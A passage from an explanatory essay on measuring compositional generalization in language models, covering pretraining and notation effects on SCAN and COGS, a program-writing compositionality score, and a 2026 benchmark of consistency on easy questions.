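Exposure also can't explain all the benefits of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Both benchmarks are in English, so these models had little chance to see the withheld combinations and must have learned something more general that helped. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, so the pretraining data has to resemble the task in some way.

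Yagcioglu and colleagues argue that the gap on kitchen videos points to a real weakness, because the models did badly on new pairs even though they may have been pretrained on similar ones.

But pretraining exposes a model to familiar combinations as well as new ones, and perhaps to the familiar ones more often. If this made both kinds easier by the same amount, the gap would stay the same. Reading "cut celery" in a recipe is also different from predicting it as the cook's next action. And the random split allowed prompts that contained the exact answer. A failure to compose is therefore only one possible explanation for the gap.

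Unfamiliar notation is another, as the Python experiments with GPT-3.5 suggested. It also affects networks without pretraining. Han and Padó rewrote SCAN's outputs in a compact form, so that "LOOK LOOK" became "LOOK * 2". With the same commands and withheld combinations, a standard transformer then scored 41.7% on the first split, compared with 0.4% in earlier work with the original outputs. Much of the difficulty behind the near-zero score was therefore in writing out the answer rather than in composing.

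The equivalent sequences that Pruthi and colleagues found cause the opposite error by making a test look harder than it is. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it does something new, not just because its parts appear in a different order. That definition would be stricter than the one most benchmarks in this field use.

### Measuring composition without a split

Since nobody can check everything a large model has read, some researchers want to stop withholding combinations. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) show the model all the data and ask it to write a program that reproduces the data. A model that recognises the parts should be able to write a short list of rules, while one that doesn't will have to list every case.

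Their task turns a string of four letters into a grid of 16 cells. Each position in the string has two possible letters and controls four cells, so there are 16 possible strings. The ideal program needs only eight rules, one for each letter. Each rule links one letter to four cells and so has a size of 5, for a total of 40. A program that lists all 16 strings with their complete grids has 16 entries of size 20, for a total of 320. The score puts these two extremes at 100 and 0:

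score = 100 × (320 − size − 20 × errors) / (320 − 40)

The result can't go below 0 or above 100. A program of size 160 with no errors would score about 57, and so would a program of size 40 that got six of the 16 strings wrong.

Models did much better when the pattern was easy to see in text:

| Model | Each letter controls a row | Each letter controls a 2×2 block | Each letter controls random cells |
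|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All three patterns have the same compositional structure, and the models could have found it by comparing strings that differ in one letter. The results therefore suggest that these models, all from 2024 and early 2025, relied on the layout to find the parts.

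The scores may not measure the ability that a compositional split tests. Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary test, in which models saw eight of the 16 examples and had to produce grids for new strings. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 86.7% of these right with the 2×2 blocks, but its program scored 1.9. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. Xu and colleagues say there is no evidence that the rules a model writes are the ones it uses to produce an answer.

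The request also allows a sensible model to score zero. A program that lists 16 correct cases reproduces the data, and it might be the safest one to write for such a small dataset, but the score treats this choice as a lack of composition. Turning the programs into rules also depends on hand-made procedures that might not work for more complicated tasks. Still, the method avoids deciding which combinations are new, and it can reveal what kind of rule a model finds. For now, it is a useful addition to compositional splits but can't replace them.

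### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

Old benchmark scores can seem absurd given what models can now do. Models have contributed to computer-checked proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis and of results on the Navier–Stokes problem, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions when introducing its test of easy questions. The test has 136 families of four closely related prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Prompts in a family differ in names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

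Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four correct answers to each of its four prompts. A single mistake in the 16 answers counts as failure:

| Model | Accuracy on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

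The models rarely lacked the skill completely. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four prompts. Different models tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt and did well on the other three. Something about the prompt itself seems to make it hard, as Bogin and colleagues found with semantic parsing.

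These failures are only loosely related to new combinations. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Only 8% seem to come from following a familiar pattern where it didn't apply, as when a model gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle although the question had changed a key detail. The test also exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong. People working without tools were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompt of each family, which is lower than the best models' scores on one try, but nobody measured whether people would get all 16 answers right.

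A model can prove a theorem without being able to answer easy questions consistently. It needs only one correct proof, and a computer can pick that out from the failed attempts. If a model finds a proof in 1% of its attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding one in 500 attempts. But a model that answers each easy question correctly 99% of the time has only an 85% chance of getting 16 in a row right. A checked proof is correct whatever mistakes the model makes elsewhere, and such proofs make it hard to believe that models can never combine known ideas in new ways. They don't show that a model will do so every time, or that it can count mugs in a picture.

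For the same reason, neither result shows how large the gap on a compositional split would be for a current model, and nor do tests of models from 2022 to 2024. Many of those models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which can affect scores a lot even on easy questions. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 55.0% on one try without reasoning and 83.8% with a high level of reasoning. Models are also changing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 both came out between late July and late November 2026, and the share of families with all 16 answers correct rose by 24 points from 5.1 to 5.2.
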